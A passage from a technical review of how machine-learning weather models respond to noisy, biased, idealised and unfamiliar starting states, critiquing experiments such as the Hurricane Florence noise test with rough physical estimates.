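If the truth behaves like one more member drawn from the same distribution, $R$ is close to 1 (about 5% below it with ten members, because the mean of so few is uncertain). A lower value means the ensemble is overconfident. In a noise test, this is often because the model has damped the perturbations instead of letting them grow. A value of 1 doesn't establish skill, since an ensemble of states drawn at random from past years has the right spread for its very large error. It also doesn't show that the model responds correctly to the noise, because a tester can usually reach 1 by injecting more.

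Storm positions need separate treatment because the average of several tracks may be one that no member predicts. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble split into distinct clusters that the mean position could not represent. Chalumeau and colleagues instead place a smooth bump of probability at each member's position and add the bumps into a density $\hat p$. Their score is the average of $-\log\hat p$ at the observed positions, where lower is better.

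The score includes only members that still have an identifiable storm, so a model could lose most of its storms and still score well on the rest. The share of members with a matching track is therefore reported too. In 2025, this share was 66% for ECMWF's ensemble and 79% for the best learned model. The reference analysis reached only 96%, so some of the failures must come from the tracking program.

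### Differences between paired runs

When the perturbation is tiny, researchers usually ignore the truth and measure how fast the perturbed run separates from the control run. A common choice is difference kinetic energy, which for wind differences $\Delta u$ (west to east) and $\Delta v$ (south to north) is

$$\mathrm{DKE} = \tfrac12\,\overline{(\Delta u)^2+(\Delta v)^2}.$$

Difference kinetic energy (DKE) can be averaged over one level or the whole depth of the atmosphere, and a spectrum of the wind differences shows which scales they occupy. Because DKE is a squared quantity, its exponential growth rate is twice that of the wind differences. If the differences double every day, DKE quadruples, so a tester who compares the growth rate of one with a published rate for the other will be wrong by a factor of two. DKE levels off at twice the kinetic energy of ordinary weather variations because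 two unrelated states have a mean squared difference of $2\sigma^2$.

Difference kinetic energy (DKE) detects a model that damps small differences between runs or amplifies them too slowly. It misses differences in temperature and humidity until they affect the wind. It also does not show whether the runs diverge as the atmosphere would, since two forecasts can separate at a realistic rate while both become unrealistic.

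### Lost lead time

Kilometres, hPa and CRPS units are hard to compare, so it helps to convert a loss of accuracy into time. If $E_c(t)$ and $E_p(t)$ are the control and perturbed errors at lead time $t$, the lost lead time $\tau$ is the solution of

$$E_c(t+\tau) = E_p(t).$$

Forecast degradation can be expressed as lost lead time, which is the horizontal gap between the error curves of the degraded and undegraded forecasts. For hurricanes, the official Atlantic track errors for 2025 give a rough conversion. They grew by 263 km between lead times of 12 hours and five days, or about 2.4 km per hour, so an extra 50 km of track error corresponds to about 20 hours of lost lead time.

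Lost lead time has the same limitations as the score used to calculate it. ECMWF's ensemble mean is ahead of the unperturbed forecast when measured by RMSE. But Bonavita and Geer found it 18 to 24 hours behind when they used information error to compare forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa surface in the northern extratropics, at lead times of five to ten days. A figure in hours should therefore be reported with the score used and the forecast lead time.

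The conversion is least reliable at the two ends of a forecast. At hour 0, white noise may be as large as the control run's error at day three. The conversion then gives a loss of three days, even though the model may remove most of the noise in one step. Late in the forecast, the curves flatten as they approach saturation, so the same uncertainty in the score means a larger uncertainty in time. With the logistic curve from the previous section, an uncertainty of 2 units in the score corresponds to about three hours at day seven and half a day at day ten.

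## Random noise added to a real storm

The simplest way to degrade a starting state is to add a random number to every value in it. Lizerbram and colleagues did this with Hurricane Florence, which struck North Carolina in September 2018, and concluded that FourCastNetv2 is robust to imperfect starts. The predicted storm stayed roughly on course even with a lot of noise. But white noise barely changes the large-scale winds that steer a hurricane, so this kind of robustness is easier to achieve than it sounds.

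### The Florence experiment

FourCastNetv2 describes the atmosphere with 73 variables on a quarter-degree grid. Eight are single-layer variables, such as sea-level pressure and the wind 10 m above the ground. The other 65 are temperature, geopotential height, relative humidity and two wind components at each of 13 pressure levels. The model forecasts in six-hour steps and is deterministic, so runs from the same date can differ only because of the noise. Lehmann and colleagues give 1979 to 2015 as the training period of SFNO, the network design behind FourCastNetv2, so the training data did not include Florence.

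The control run started from ERA5 at 00:00 UTC on 13 September and lasted 84 hours. For the perturbed runs, Lizerbram and colleagues added a random number $\xi$ to the value of each variable $x$ at each grid point, drawn from a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean} = \pm\alpha\mu_x, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \beta\sigma_x.$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the variable's mean and standard deviation, $\beta$ is the noise level, and $\alpha$ adds a constant bias. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could each be 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 or 50%. The team drew noise independently for every grid point and variable, and repeated each noise level with 30 random seeds.

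The paper does not give the standard deviations or the area used to compute them. Global sea-level pressure has a standard deviation of roughly 13 hPa. At that value, 5% noise is 0.65 hPa at each point, 20% is 2.6 hPa and 50% is 6.5 hPa.

Track error stayed low and stable up to 10% noise and rose at 20% and above. Even at 50% noise, the forecast storm moved in broadly the right direction.

Between the start and end of the forecast, the distribution of pressure errors widened with 0 to 5% noise and narrowed with 20 to 50% noise, both in a box around the storm (30–40°N, 70–90°W) and over the globe. At the end, 99% of the global errors lay within ±7.5 hPa for noise levels up to 20%, and within ±15 hPa for 50%.

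In the storm box, the final distributions had a longer positive tail at every noise level because the forecast pressure near the storm's centre was too high. Forecast storms were too weak and faded too early even without noise, so the noise did not cause this fault. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* had already reported that storms were too weak in Pangu-Weather's undisturbed forecasts for 2018.

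Two of the summary statistics can make the forecasts look better than they were. Excess kurtosis in the storm box peaked in mid-forecast and then fell towards zero. Florence came ashore on 14 September and weakened over land, so a forecast with too weak a storm had less intensity to underestimate by the end. At 50% noise, the average error returned to nearly zero, whereas at lower levels it kept rising. Track errors were largest at 50%, so the average was probably small because errors of opposite sign cancelled out.

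Lizerbram and colleagues suggest that the model may preserve a hurricane's motion even when noise heavily distorts its structure, and they say that it actively reduces forecast error under heavy noise. Simple averaging may explain both effects.

### Why the track survives

A hurricane drifts mostly with the average wind over a region much larger than itself, say 1,000 km across. A square of that size contains about 1,300 quarter-degree cells if each is 28 km wide (nearer 1,600 at Florence's latitude, where the cells are narrower). The average of $N$ independent random numbers, each with standard deviation $s$, has standard deviation

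$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{1300}} \approx \frac{s}{36}.$$

White noise that looks overwhelming on a map therefore shrinks about 36-fold at the scale that matters for steering.

The 500 hPa geopotential, a standard guide to the steering flow, ranges from about 48,000 m²/s² in polar winter to 58,000 m²/s² in the tropics. Its global standard deviation is roughly 3,300 m²/s², so noise at the 50% level is 1,650 m²/s² at each point, equivalent to raising or lowering the pressure surface by 168 m. Averaged over the square, the noise is 46 m²/s², or less than 5 m.

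Steering depends on differences in geopotential between places, and differences are more sensitive to noise than averages are. Away from the equator, the wind is roughly

$$V = \frac{1}{f}\,\frac{\Delta\Phi}{\Delta x},$$

where $\Delta\Phi$ is the geopotential difference over a distance $\Delta x$, and $f$, which reflects the Earth's rotation, is $8.4\times10^{-5}$ per second at 35°N. A steering wind of 5 m/s needs a difference of about 420 m²/s² over 1,000 km. The noise in the difference between two neighbouring squares is $\sqrt2$ times the noise in one square's average. At the 50% level that is 65 m²/s², enough to change the steering wind by about 0.8 m/s.

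The table below extends this to other noise levels. The drift is how far off course the storm would be after 84 hours if the steering error lasted that long. The last column combines the drift with an assumed control-run error of 100 km by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is correct for independent errors.

| Noise level | Noise at one point (m²/s²) | Noise in 1,000 km average (m²/s²) | Steering error (m/s) | Drift after 84 h (km) | Total track error (km) |
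|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 165 | 5 | 0.08 | 23 | 103 |
| 10% | 330 | 9 | 0.15 | 47 | 110 |
| 20% | 660 | 18 | 0.31 | 94 | 137 |
| 50% | 1,650 | 46 | 0.77 | 234 | 254 |

The last column stays nearly flat up to 10% and climbs from 20%, as Lizerbram and colleagues observed. The numbers are rough, and the agreement in shape doesn't prove that the model's errors arose this way. The steering errors are probably too high, because the model also receives winds. If mid-level winds have a standard deviation of 12 m/s, 50% noise in them averages out to less than 0.2 m/s over the square. The estimate's only assumption about FourCastNetv2 is that it moves storms with the large-scale flow. Small responses barely show in total error, which is enough to explain the apparent threshold between 10 and 20%.

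Correlated noise is a much harder test than white noise at the same percentage. Suppose the correlation between two points falls with their distance $r$ as $e^{-r^2/2L^2}$, with $L$ = 200 km. Averaging over the 1,000 km square then shrinks the noise only about 2.4-fold, because the square contains few independent patches. After this averaging, 50% white noise is no larger than correlated noise of about 3%. A claim that a model withstands "50% noise" is therefore hard to interpret without the correlation length.

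Some ensemble studies already use spatially correlated noise. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) describes perturbations built from smooth random fields on the sphere, with a set correlation structure and an amplitude proportional to each variable's climatological standard deviation. Repeating the Florence runs with such fields, at several values of $L$, would take a small code change and would show whether the tracks stay accurate because the model handles errors well or because the errors average out.

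The percentage is not comparable between models either. *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (2024) notes that the developers of the original FourCastNet made ensembles by adding independent noise of 0.3 standard deviations, whereas noise 300 times smaller (0.001 standard deviations) worked better in early trials with Pangu-Weather.

### Would a smoother do as well?

The narrowing of the error distributions does not by itself show that the model is correcting its input, because any procedure that removes most of the noise will produce the same pattern. At hour 0, the error is only the added noise, because the verification reference is the same ERA5 state. At the end, the error is the control run's error plus any remaining noise. The distribution will therefore widen if the noise was smaller than the control run's final error, and narrow if it was larger and the model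 removed most of it.

A crude example is to replace each value in the starting state by the average over a box of 5 by 5 grid points. That cuts white noise fivefold. Suppose the control run's final pressure error has a standard deviation of 2 hPa and the remaining noise neither grows nor shrinks during the forecast. With 13 hPa as the standard deviation of pressure, the widths are as follows:

| Noise level | Width at hour 0 (hPa) | Width at hour 84 (hPa) | Change |
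|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.0 | widens |
| 5% | 0.65 | 2.0 | widens |
| 20% | 2.6 | 2.1 | narrows |
| 50% | 6.5 | 2.4 | narrows |

So a moving average followed by an ordinary forecast would reproduce the main finding about the distributions. It would also tend to weaken storms. If a hurricane's pressure dip is 40 hPa deep and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 km, the 5-by-5 average makes it about 5 hPa too shallow, which adds to the positive tail near the storm.

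Lehmann and colleagues found direct evidence that the network smooths. They added white noise of one standard deviation, twice the highest level in the Florence test, to several models. They describe SFNO's response as progressive low-pass filtering, which removes short waves and keeps long ones. SFNO's design may cause part of this smoothing. Its reference configuration does its central calculations on a grid of 240 by 480 points, so each internal cell covers about nine input points, and averaging over nine points would by itself cut white noise threefold. This can't be the full explanation, because SFNO also has a connection that carries the input directly to the output.

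Smoothing does not fully explain the Florence results. In the storm box, the quantiles of the pressure error spread further apart after heavy noise before contracting, whereas a moving average would have narrowed them immediately. Errors from the weakening forecast storm may explain the early spread, since they affect the extremes most. The global errors after 50% noise also had a 99% range with limits twice as wide as those for lower noise levels. If the errors filled that range, FourCastNetv2 removed less of the noise than the 5-by-5 average would have.

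An easy way to test whether the model does better than a smoother is to smooth the noisy state with a fixed filter, run the same model from the result, and compare its errors with those of the unsmoothed run. A model that recognises weather patterns in noise should recover details of the storm that the filter destroys. Lizerbram and colleagues had no such baseline, so their evidence doesn't show whether the model recognises patterns or only smooths the noise.

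Other learned forecasters may not smooth noise in the same way. In the runs by Lehmann and colleagues, the same noise severely disturbed GraphCast and AIFS, whereas SFNO and Aurora returned to realistic fields. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled into unrealistic fields. When the noise was ten times stronger, however, SFNO's noisy and clean forecasts diverged rapidly.

The length of the test also matters. Lehmann and colleagues found that, over the first ten days, the difference between noisy and clean runs shrank as the model removed noise, then grew as the two forecasts developed different weather. In *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, random noise in the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather took about four days to return to its original size, on average over three winter months. An 84-hour experiment with that model would have ended before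 then. The time may differ for FourCastNetv2, but extending the forecast by a few days would show whether Florence's narrow error distributions persist or widen as the forecasts diverge.

### Finding the storm at hour 0

Noise can also affect the measurement, because the lowest pressure marks the storm's centre and the noise is still at full strength at hour 0. In the storm box of Lizerbram and colleagues, the false minimum described earlier is typically 3.5 standard deviations deep, which would be about 23 hPa at 50% noise.

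With noise added, the lowest pressure would still be inside a hurricane 40 hPa deep. The noise would only shift the apparent centre within the storm, because it can lower the pressure by an unusually large amount at a point some distance from the true centre. For the bell-shaped storm described above, the shift is typically around 35 km at 50% noise and about one grid spacing at 20%. Averaged over the 15 forecast times, a 35 km error at the start adds little more than 2 km to the mean trajectory error. Tracker noise at hour 0 therefore can't explain why the errors rise from 20% noise onward for a storm this deep.

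The tracker could pick a false minimum instead of a weaker storm, one less than 9 hPa deep at 20% noise or less than 23 hPa deep at 50%. This may also happen late in the Florence forecasts, when the real storm had weakened and the forecast storm was weaker still. If the model had removed two-thirds of the 50% noise by then, false minima would still be almost 8 hPa deep. Running the tracker on the noisy starting states, where the correct position is known, would measure its error at hour 0. A stricter tracking program would catch most of the later failures.

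### The biased runs

When Lizerbram and colleagues added noise with a non-zero mean, the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps, and they left those runs out of the main analysis. They suspect the problem comes from how the model standardises its input. The model subtracts a stored mean from each variable and divides by a stored standard deviation, so a biased variable is still off-centre after standardisation, and the offset could grow as it passes through the network.

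That may be right, but the biases were very large. The smallest was 2% of each variable's mean. For sea-level pressure, which averages about 1,011 hPa, that adds about 20 hPa at every point on Earth. Pressure in the real atmosphere can't rise that much everywhere at once, because that would require about 2% more air.

A percentage of the mean also has no consistent physical size, as the following round global values illustrate:

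| Variable | Mean | Standard deviation | 2% of the mean | Bias in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level pressure | 1,011 hPa | 13 hPa | 20 hPa | 1.6 |
| Height of the 500 hPa surface | 5,500 m | 340 m | 110 m | 0.3 |
| Temperature near the ground, in kelvin | 288 K | 20 K | 5.8 K | 0.3 |
| The same temperature, in Celsius | 15 °C | 20 °C | 0.3 °C | 0.02 |
| South-to-north wind near the ground | about 0 m/s | 5 m/s | about 0 m/s | about 0 |

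The two temperature rows describe the same air. FourCastNetv2 takes temperature in kelvin, so the 2% bias was 5.8 degrees. If the data had been in Celsius, a 2% bias would have been 0.3 degrees. Standard deviations don't have this problem, because moving a scale's zero point doesn't change them.

The bias also makes the model's pressure and height inputs physically inconsistent. A 2% bias raises sea-level pressure by about 20 hPa, which should lift the 1000 hPa surface by about 160 m. But the same bias in height lifts that surface by only about 2 m, because its mean height is about 100 m.

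Averaging over an area shrinks white noise but not a uniform bias. The pressure noise at the 50% level averages out to about 0.2 hPa over the 1,000 km square, while the "2%" bias remains 20 hPa, roughly 100 times as much. The difference between harmless noise and ruinous bias is therefore mostly one of size. The divergence shows that FourCastNetv2 fails on states far outside its training data, but not that it is sensitive to the small biases in real analyses, such as a few tenths of a degree in one layer. Testing for that sensitivity would require biases of realistic size in particular regions, with pressure, height and temperature adjusted to match.

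### White noise in physics-based models

Lizerbram and colleagues ran no physics-based model for comparison, so their results alone can't show whether FourCastNetv2 responds to noise less than it should. Physics-based models don't automatically amplify random noise either. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* describes two ways such noise can grow. Where the air is unstable enough for convection, small disturbances can spread to larger scales quickly. Elsewhere, the noise must first develop into larger patterns that the flow can amplify, which may take days.

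White noise adds independent errors to wind, pressure and temperature, which puts these fields out of balance with each other. A physics-based model sheds much of that imbalance as fast-moving waves, but the remaining noise can grow quickly. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, the smallest differences between runs of PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, much faster than in most learned forecasters.

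In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) perturbed forecasts of real western North Pacific typhoons in FuXi, a learned model, and WRF, a physics-based regional model with a 15 km grid. They used either spatially uncorrelated noise or patterns optimised to change the forecast as much as possible. Both types of perturbation had the same energy, 0.4 m²/s², which is close to the estimated size of real analysis errors. After five days, the uncorrelated noise had changed the forecast around the storm less than the optimised patterns had in both models.

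White noise is an inefficient way to disturb a typhoon forecast in both physics-based and learned models. A physics-based model would probably also have kept Florence near its track at low noise levels. If all the energy in the experiment by Pu and colleagues were in the wind, each component would be off by about 0.6 m/s, which is near the 5% level of the Florence test. At 50%, winds at neighbouring grid points would differ by many metres per second for no physical reason, and a physics-based model might become unstable or crash. It is useful for a learned model to remain stable under such noise, but real analyses don't contain errors of this kind.

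### Perturbing the storm itself

Researchers can also perturb the storm instead of the grid points. In *How Initial Perturbations Affect AI-Driven Tropical Cyclone Predictions?*, Zhu and An (2026) tested Pangu-Weather with cyclones in the tropical Atlantic and the western North Pacific, against a background of seasonal average conditions. They moved the storm's starting position by 50 km or raised or lowered its central pressure by 1 to 3 hPa. Forecasts were highly sensitive to the starting storm in both basins, but the Atlantic needed larger perturbations. The pressure changes produced meaningful spread in the western North Pacific but not in the Atlantic, where Zhu and An would have expected a physics-based model to respond. The response to the 50 km shifts differed from expectations in both basins.

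These perturbations are much smaller than those in the Florence test, but they are coherent, so averaging removes much less of them. A 3 hPa change with the same bell shape as the storm above alters the average pressure over a 1,000 km square by about 0.2 hPa, as much as 50% white noise does. The change is also concentrated where the storm is, and it resembles an error that could occur in a real analysis, with the storm slightly too strong or too weak.

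The Atlantic result therefore suggests that Pangu-Weather can damp or fail to respond to even a coherent change to a storm, which the averaging argument cannot explain. If FourCastNetv2 shares this pattern, Florence, an Atlantic hurricane, may be a less demanding test than a typhoon would have been. That is uncertain because the models differ, and the conference abstract by Zhu and An gives neither growth rates nor the number of storms. Its comparison with physics-based models is based on their typical behaviour, not on matching runs.

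*Uncertainty of AI models in tropical cyclone forecasts* (Duan, 2025) also reports a contrast between regions. For storms in the Bay of Bengal, Pangu-Weather's tracks were predictable for only about 24 hours, after which the model's own errors dominated. For typhoons in the northwest Pacific, FuXi was strongly sensitive to the starting state. Both the region and the model differed, so either could explain the contrast. Zhu and An kept the model fixed, which makes their contrast easier to attribute to the storms' surroundings. Running the Florence noise test on a set of typhoons with the same model, FourCastNetv2, would show whether the model's stable tracks also depend on the basin.

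## Meaningless, idealised and unfamiliar starting states

Even at the highest noise level, the Florence runs started from the real weather of 13 September 2018 with noise added. Other tests depart further from ordinary forecasting by starting a model from random numbers alone, from a simplified atmosphere with one disturbance in it, or from climates and storms unlike those in the training data. A random start has no correct forecast. For a simplified atmosphere, theory gives the correct response at least roughly, and for an unfamiliar but realistic state, the tester can compare the forecast with what happened next.

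### Pure noise

Lizerbram and colleagues replaced FourCastNetv2's entire starting state with random numbers. They drew the numbers from four distributions (normal, lognormal, uniform and chi-squared), scaled them to match ERA5's values, and ran the model for 84 hours. From all four starts, sea-level pressure and most of the other fields developed into smooth, coherent maps.

Surface pressure kept much of the noise and showed only faint patterns by the end. Relative humidity at 100 hPa formed coherent patterns but kept physically impossible negative values from the starting state.

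The final state contradicts itself because its surface pressure is noisy and its sea-level pressure is smooth. Over the ocean the surface is at sea level, so the two pressures must be equal there. Terrain may be the cause of the mismatch. Surface pressure falls by roughly 100 hPa per kilometre of height, so real maps of it contain sharp, fixed detail, which a model can predict well by copying the input's fine detail. Fine detail in sea-level pressure is weaker and doesn't last. This explanation is a guess, which a tester could check by looking at how the model handles noise in surface pressure alone.

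Smooth maps from a random start are not a sign of forecasting skill, because the random numbers contain no information about the weather of 16 September 2018. A forecast computed from them can't be expected to beat climatology. The error histograms still narrowed, but replacing noise with any typical pressure map would narrow them.

The experiment shows a pull towards learned patterns. Lizerbram and colleagues describe the model as gradually "forgetting" the incoherent input and imposing weather patterns from its training. They found that the four final states had similar histograms, but very different maps can have similar histograms. A point-by-point comparison would show whether the model produces the same default map from every start or different weather from each.

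This pull can hide bad input from a human forecaster. If a software fault scrambles the analysis before it reaches the model, a physics-based model would probably crash or fill its first maps with violent waves, and someone would notice. A learned model may instead produce a normal-looking pressure chart for day three. Centres therefore need to check the starting state itself, for instance against the previous cycle's short forecast.

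Lizerbram and colleagues suggest restricting variables to their physical range, such as 0 to 100% for relative humidity. That would remove the negative values, but also one of the few visible signs that the input was meaningless.

### Disturbances with a known outcome

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather states for which the right response is known. They began with an average atmosphere $\bar x$, such as the mean of all December–February states, which is smoother than any single state in the training data. The network $F$ would normally change this state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

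$$x_{n+1} = F(x_n) - \left[F(\bar x) - \bar x\right] + q.$$

With $x_n = \bar x$ and $q = 0$, the result is $\bar x$ again, so any change must come from a disturbance in the starting state or from $q$, a constant push used in only one test. The researchers expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training rules that out. In the real atmosphere, waves carry the effect outwards at a limited speed.

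The test with constant heating warmed the tropical air around 120°E by 0.1 K per day. Winds converged along the equator towards the western end of the heating, with a cyclonic circulation on either side of the equator, as in the classical theory of tropical heating. Waves then spread into both hemispheres. They were larger in the Northern Hemisphere, where it was winter, and the height of the 500 hPa surface there had changed by more than 100 m in places by day 20.

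The test of an ordinary winter storm began with a trough of low pressure added at 500 hPa near Japan. A surface low formed to its east, as forecasters would expect. By day four the surface low lay almost directly under the trough, which is typical of a mature storm, and the disturbance had spread to western North America. The same experiment in a summer atmosphere gave much weaker storms.

Their hardest test lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 m and changed nothing else, which created a low with no wind around it. Outside the tropics, winds circle a real low because the pressure force and the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation almost cancel (geostrophic balance). After one hour in Pangu-Weather, air was flowing into the low at about 5 m/s, and the low had filled to −89 m. After three hours, the wind had reached 10 m/s and turned clockwise, and the low was at −74 m. By six hours, the wind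 blew almost along the contours, and the low had filled to −58 m.

That timing is about right. At 40°N the Coriolis parameter $f$ is $9.4\times10^{-5}$ per second. Air that starts from rest under a constant pressure force turns through an angle of $ft/2$ in time $t$, so a 90° turn takes

$$\frac{\pi}{f} \approx 9.3\ \text{hours}.$$

Air that is already moving, with no pressure force on it, turns twice as fast and takes 4.7 hours. The pressure force in the experiment weakened as the low filled, so the time should lie between the two. The agreement is more impressive because Hakim and Masanam used the 1-, 3- and 6-hour versions of Pangu-Weather, which were trained separately. On the equator, where the Coriolis effect vanishes, the air flowed straight towards the centre of the low, as it should.

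In the last test, Hakim and Masanam added a weak low over the tropical Atlantic to an average July–September atmosphere. Lows shallower than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while deeper ones grew rapidly into hurricanes and followed a familiar path around the subtropical high. When they removed all water vapour, a disturbance that had previously grown fast now decayed.

A model that only returned typical weather might turn a trough into a storm. It would be less likely to produce the right adjustment around a windless low, which is rare in the training data, or to change its response correctly with season, latitude and moisture. These tests are therefore evidence that the model responds correctly, at least in direction and rough size. However, Hakim and Masanam ran no physics-based model on the same cases and judged the results mostly by their resemblance to earlier research. A 100 m error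 at 500 hPa is also far larger than the errors in a modern analysis, so passing these tests doesn't show that the model responds correctly to small errors.

*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) extends the method to versions of AIFS that also forecast waves and sea ice. In one experiment, isolated patches of long swell start on an otherwise calm ocean, a combination missing from the training data. The swell crossed the ocean coherently, and wind raised new waves elsewhere. A stricter test would compare the swell's speed with the theoretical value for deep water, $gT/4\pi$, where $T$ is the wave period and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For the periods of 25 to 30 seconds in this experiment, that is about 3,400 to 4,000 km in two days. The version used in this experiment had no sea-ice variable and inferred the ice from the waves,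 so with a calm ocean as input it put the Antarctic ice edge too far north.

Another experiment removed all sea ice from the starting state and warmed the water where the ice had been by up to 2 K. The ice returned first in whichever hemisphere was in its freezing season, and its extent recovered faster than its volume. The developers interpret this as realistic physics, but a model that drifted back to normal conditions for the season would produce a similar pattern. Its ice extent would also recover before volume, because extent includes any area with more than a small concentration of ice. Repeating the run with warmer water would help to distinguish between these explanations, since real water takes longer to freeze if it starts warmer.

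### Checking the balance between wind and pressure

A tester can also look for geostrophic balance in ordinary forecasts. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* for Bris, a learned model from Norway's weather service with a 2.5 km grid over northern Europe. They compared its forecasts of Poly, a severe storm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023, with those of a physics-based model on the same grid. Bris had the lower RMSE for wind. But where geostrophic balance should roughly hold, Bris's winds departed from it much more than those of the physics-based model or the analysis, and the departures grew with lead time.

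The cause was fine-scale noise in Bris's output. Balance depends on differences between neighbouring points, so even tiny noise disrupts it badly on a fine grid. For example, independent errors of 10 cm at each point in the height of the 500 hPa surface would change each component of the geostrophic wind, calculated over two grid lengths (5 km), by about 2.4 m/s at the latitude of the North Sea. On ERA5's 31 km grid, the same errors would change each component by only 0.2 m/s. When Pasquini and colleagues averaged Bris's fields over 13 by 13 points, about 32 km across, the balance came close to that of the other two datasets.

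The result therefore doesn't contradict the adjustment test in Pangu-Weather, which used a disturbance many hundreds of kilometres wide. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) converted the internal states of GraphCast, Aurora and a smaller model, ArchesWeather, into weather maps after each stage of the computation. They also found that large-scale wind and pressure were well balanced from the start, while smaller scales came into balance in the later stages.

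A model's winds can be too close to balance. Near the centre of a storm, the relevant balance is gradient-wind balance, which also includes the centrifugal force. Pasquini and colleagues smoothed the height field before testing for this balance and found that Bris's winds stayed mostly within 5 m/s of it, whereas those of the physics-based model and the analysis departed by up to three times as much. Real storms are partly out of balance because they are moving and changing. A tester should therefore compare a model's departures with those in an analysis rather than just look for small ones.

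In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026), Diggikar, Halem and Raman tested balance by intervening during a forecast. They let four models run freely for 30 days, long enough to lose all connection with the actual weather. For the next 30 days they replaced the temperature field with the true one every six hours and checked whether the winds and other fields also moved towards the truth. They ran similar experiments with wind. By their measure, the benefit to fields they had not replaced was 52% for Prithvi WxC (a model from NASA and IBM), 46% for Aurora, 43% for FourCastNetv2 and 21% for GraphCast. GraphCast also became unstable when they replaced temperature at all 37 levels, but not when they left out the top 11.

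This design has a definite right answer, which most idealised tests lack. However, it does not show how a model handles a single imperfect start, because the tester keeps supplying perfect data.

### Colder and warmer climates

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, used states that are realistic but come from another climate. They ran ten-day forecasts with AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The 1955 states came from ERA5, the 2023 states from ECMWF's operational analysis, and the 2049 states from a physics-based climate simulation in which the world was 1.5 K warmer than in 2023 and 2.9 K warmer than before industrialisation.

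Errors in near-ground temperature grew similarly in all three years, so the models remained skilful, but some models drifted towards the climate of their training data. AIFS and GraphCast forecasts warmed by 0.3 K over the ten days when started from 1955 conditions. From 2049 conditions, AIFS forecasts cooled by 0.04 K per day and Pangu-Weather forecasts by 0.07 K per day.

Pangu-Weather also cooled by 0.03 K per day in both 1955 and 2023, so only about 0.04 K of its daily cooling in 2049 is due to the warmer climate. Over ten days, this adds up to 0.4 K, about a quarter of the warming between 2023 and 2049. It has little effect on RMSE, because a uniform bias of 0.4 K would raise an error of 3 K by less than 1%.

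GraphCast's global average temperature stayed accurate in 2049, but only because cooling over land offset warming over the tropical oceans. All three models cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where much of the sea ice had disappeared in the simulation. None of them takes sea ice as an input, so they forecast temperatures suited to an ice-covered sea.

Far fewer observations were available in 1955, so the higher errors in that year's test may be partly due to worse starting states and a worse reference, not to the colder climate. In the 2049 test, the simulation provides both the starting state and the truth, so the starting state is perfect and the test covers unfamiliar states but not imperfect ones. The simulation is also based on ECMWF's forecasting model. AIFS and GraphCast were trained partly on that model's output, so their 2049 results may look better than they should.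 As a check, Rackow and colleagues ran forecasts from several years of the same simulation and again found a strong cold bias only in 2049.

Ten days is also a short time for drift to build up. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared learned climate models over decades and found that they reproduced the historical climate well, but their predictions diverged in tests outside their training conditions.

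### Storms stronger than any in training

A warmer climate still consists mostly of familiar weather. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested what happens when the event itself is new to the model. They trained the original FourCastNet on ERA5 after deleting every state with a tropical sea-level pressure below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the training data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they also trained on the full data and on a set the same size as the reduced one, made by deleting other states at random. Two more sets lacked strong cyclones in just one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each set, for a total of 25 models.

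They then forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5. ERA5 somewhat weakens these storms, so Category 5 corresponds to a pressure below 970 hPa in its data. For each storm they used 51 slightly different starting states. Some forecasts started a day before the storm passed 988 hPa and others a day after.

Models trained with strong cyclones predicted the intensification fairly well, though not its full depth. In forecasts from models trained without them, storms hardly got below 980 hPa. When the forecast began after the storm had deepened past 988 hPa, the model trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken, even though the starting state contained a storm more intense than any tropical cyclone in its training data. A good starting state therefore does not guarantee a good forecast of an extreme event.

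None of the usual warning signs appeared. The models trained without strong cyclones matched the others in RMSE and anomaly correlation over the globe and the tropics, and in cyclone tracks. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the storm's pressure stayed above 980 hPa in every ensemble member, so a forecaster would have seen strong agreement on a moderate hurricane. Sun and colleagues had reduced the perturbations to a tenth of their original size, which narrows the ensemble, but larger ones would not have made up for the lack of strong cyclones in training. A few members for other storms did reach 970 hPa, but only because the model was becoming unstable.

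The training data still contained deep winter storms outside the tropics, so low pressure alone does not explain the failure. These storms work differently from hurricanes and didn't help, but training on strong cyclones in another ocean did. Models trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific still predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there, and they did as well as the fully trained model for 3 of 13 storms.

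Poor balance does not seem to be the reason either. Forecasts from both the fully trained model and the one trained without strong cyclones violated gradient-wind balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre. The fully trained model's forecasts were far more accurate, even though they were no better balanced.

Sun and colleagues added random noise with a variance of 0.3 to the inputs during training because they found it essential for stable forecasts. In standardised units, that is a standard deviation of 0.55, slightly above the highest noise level in the Florence test, so testing such a model with white noise would largely repeat its training.

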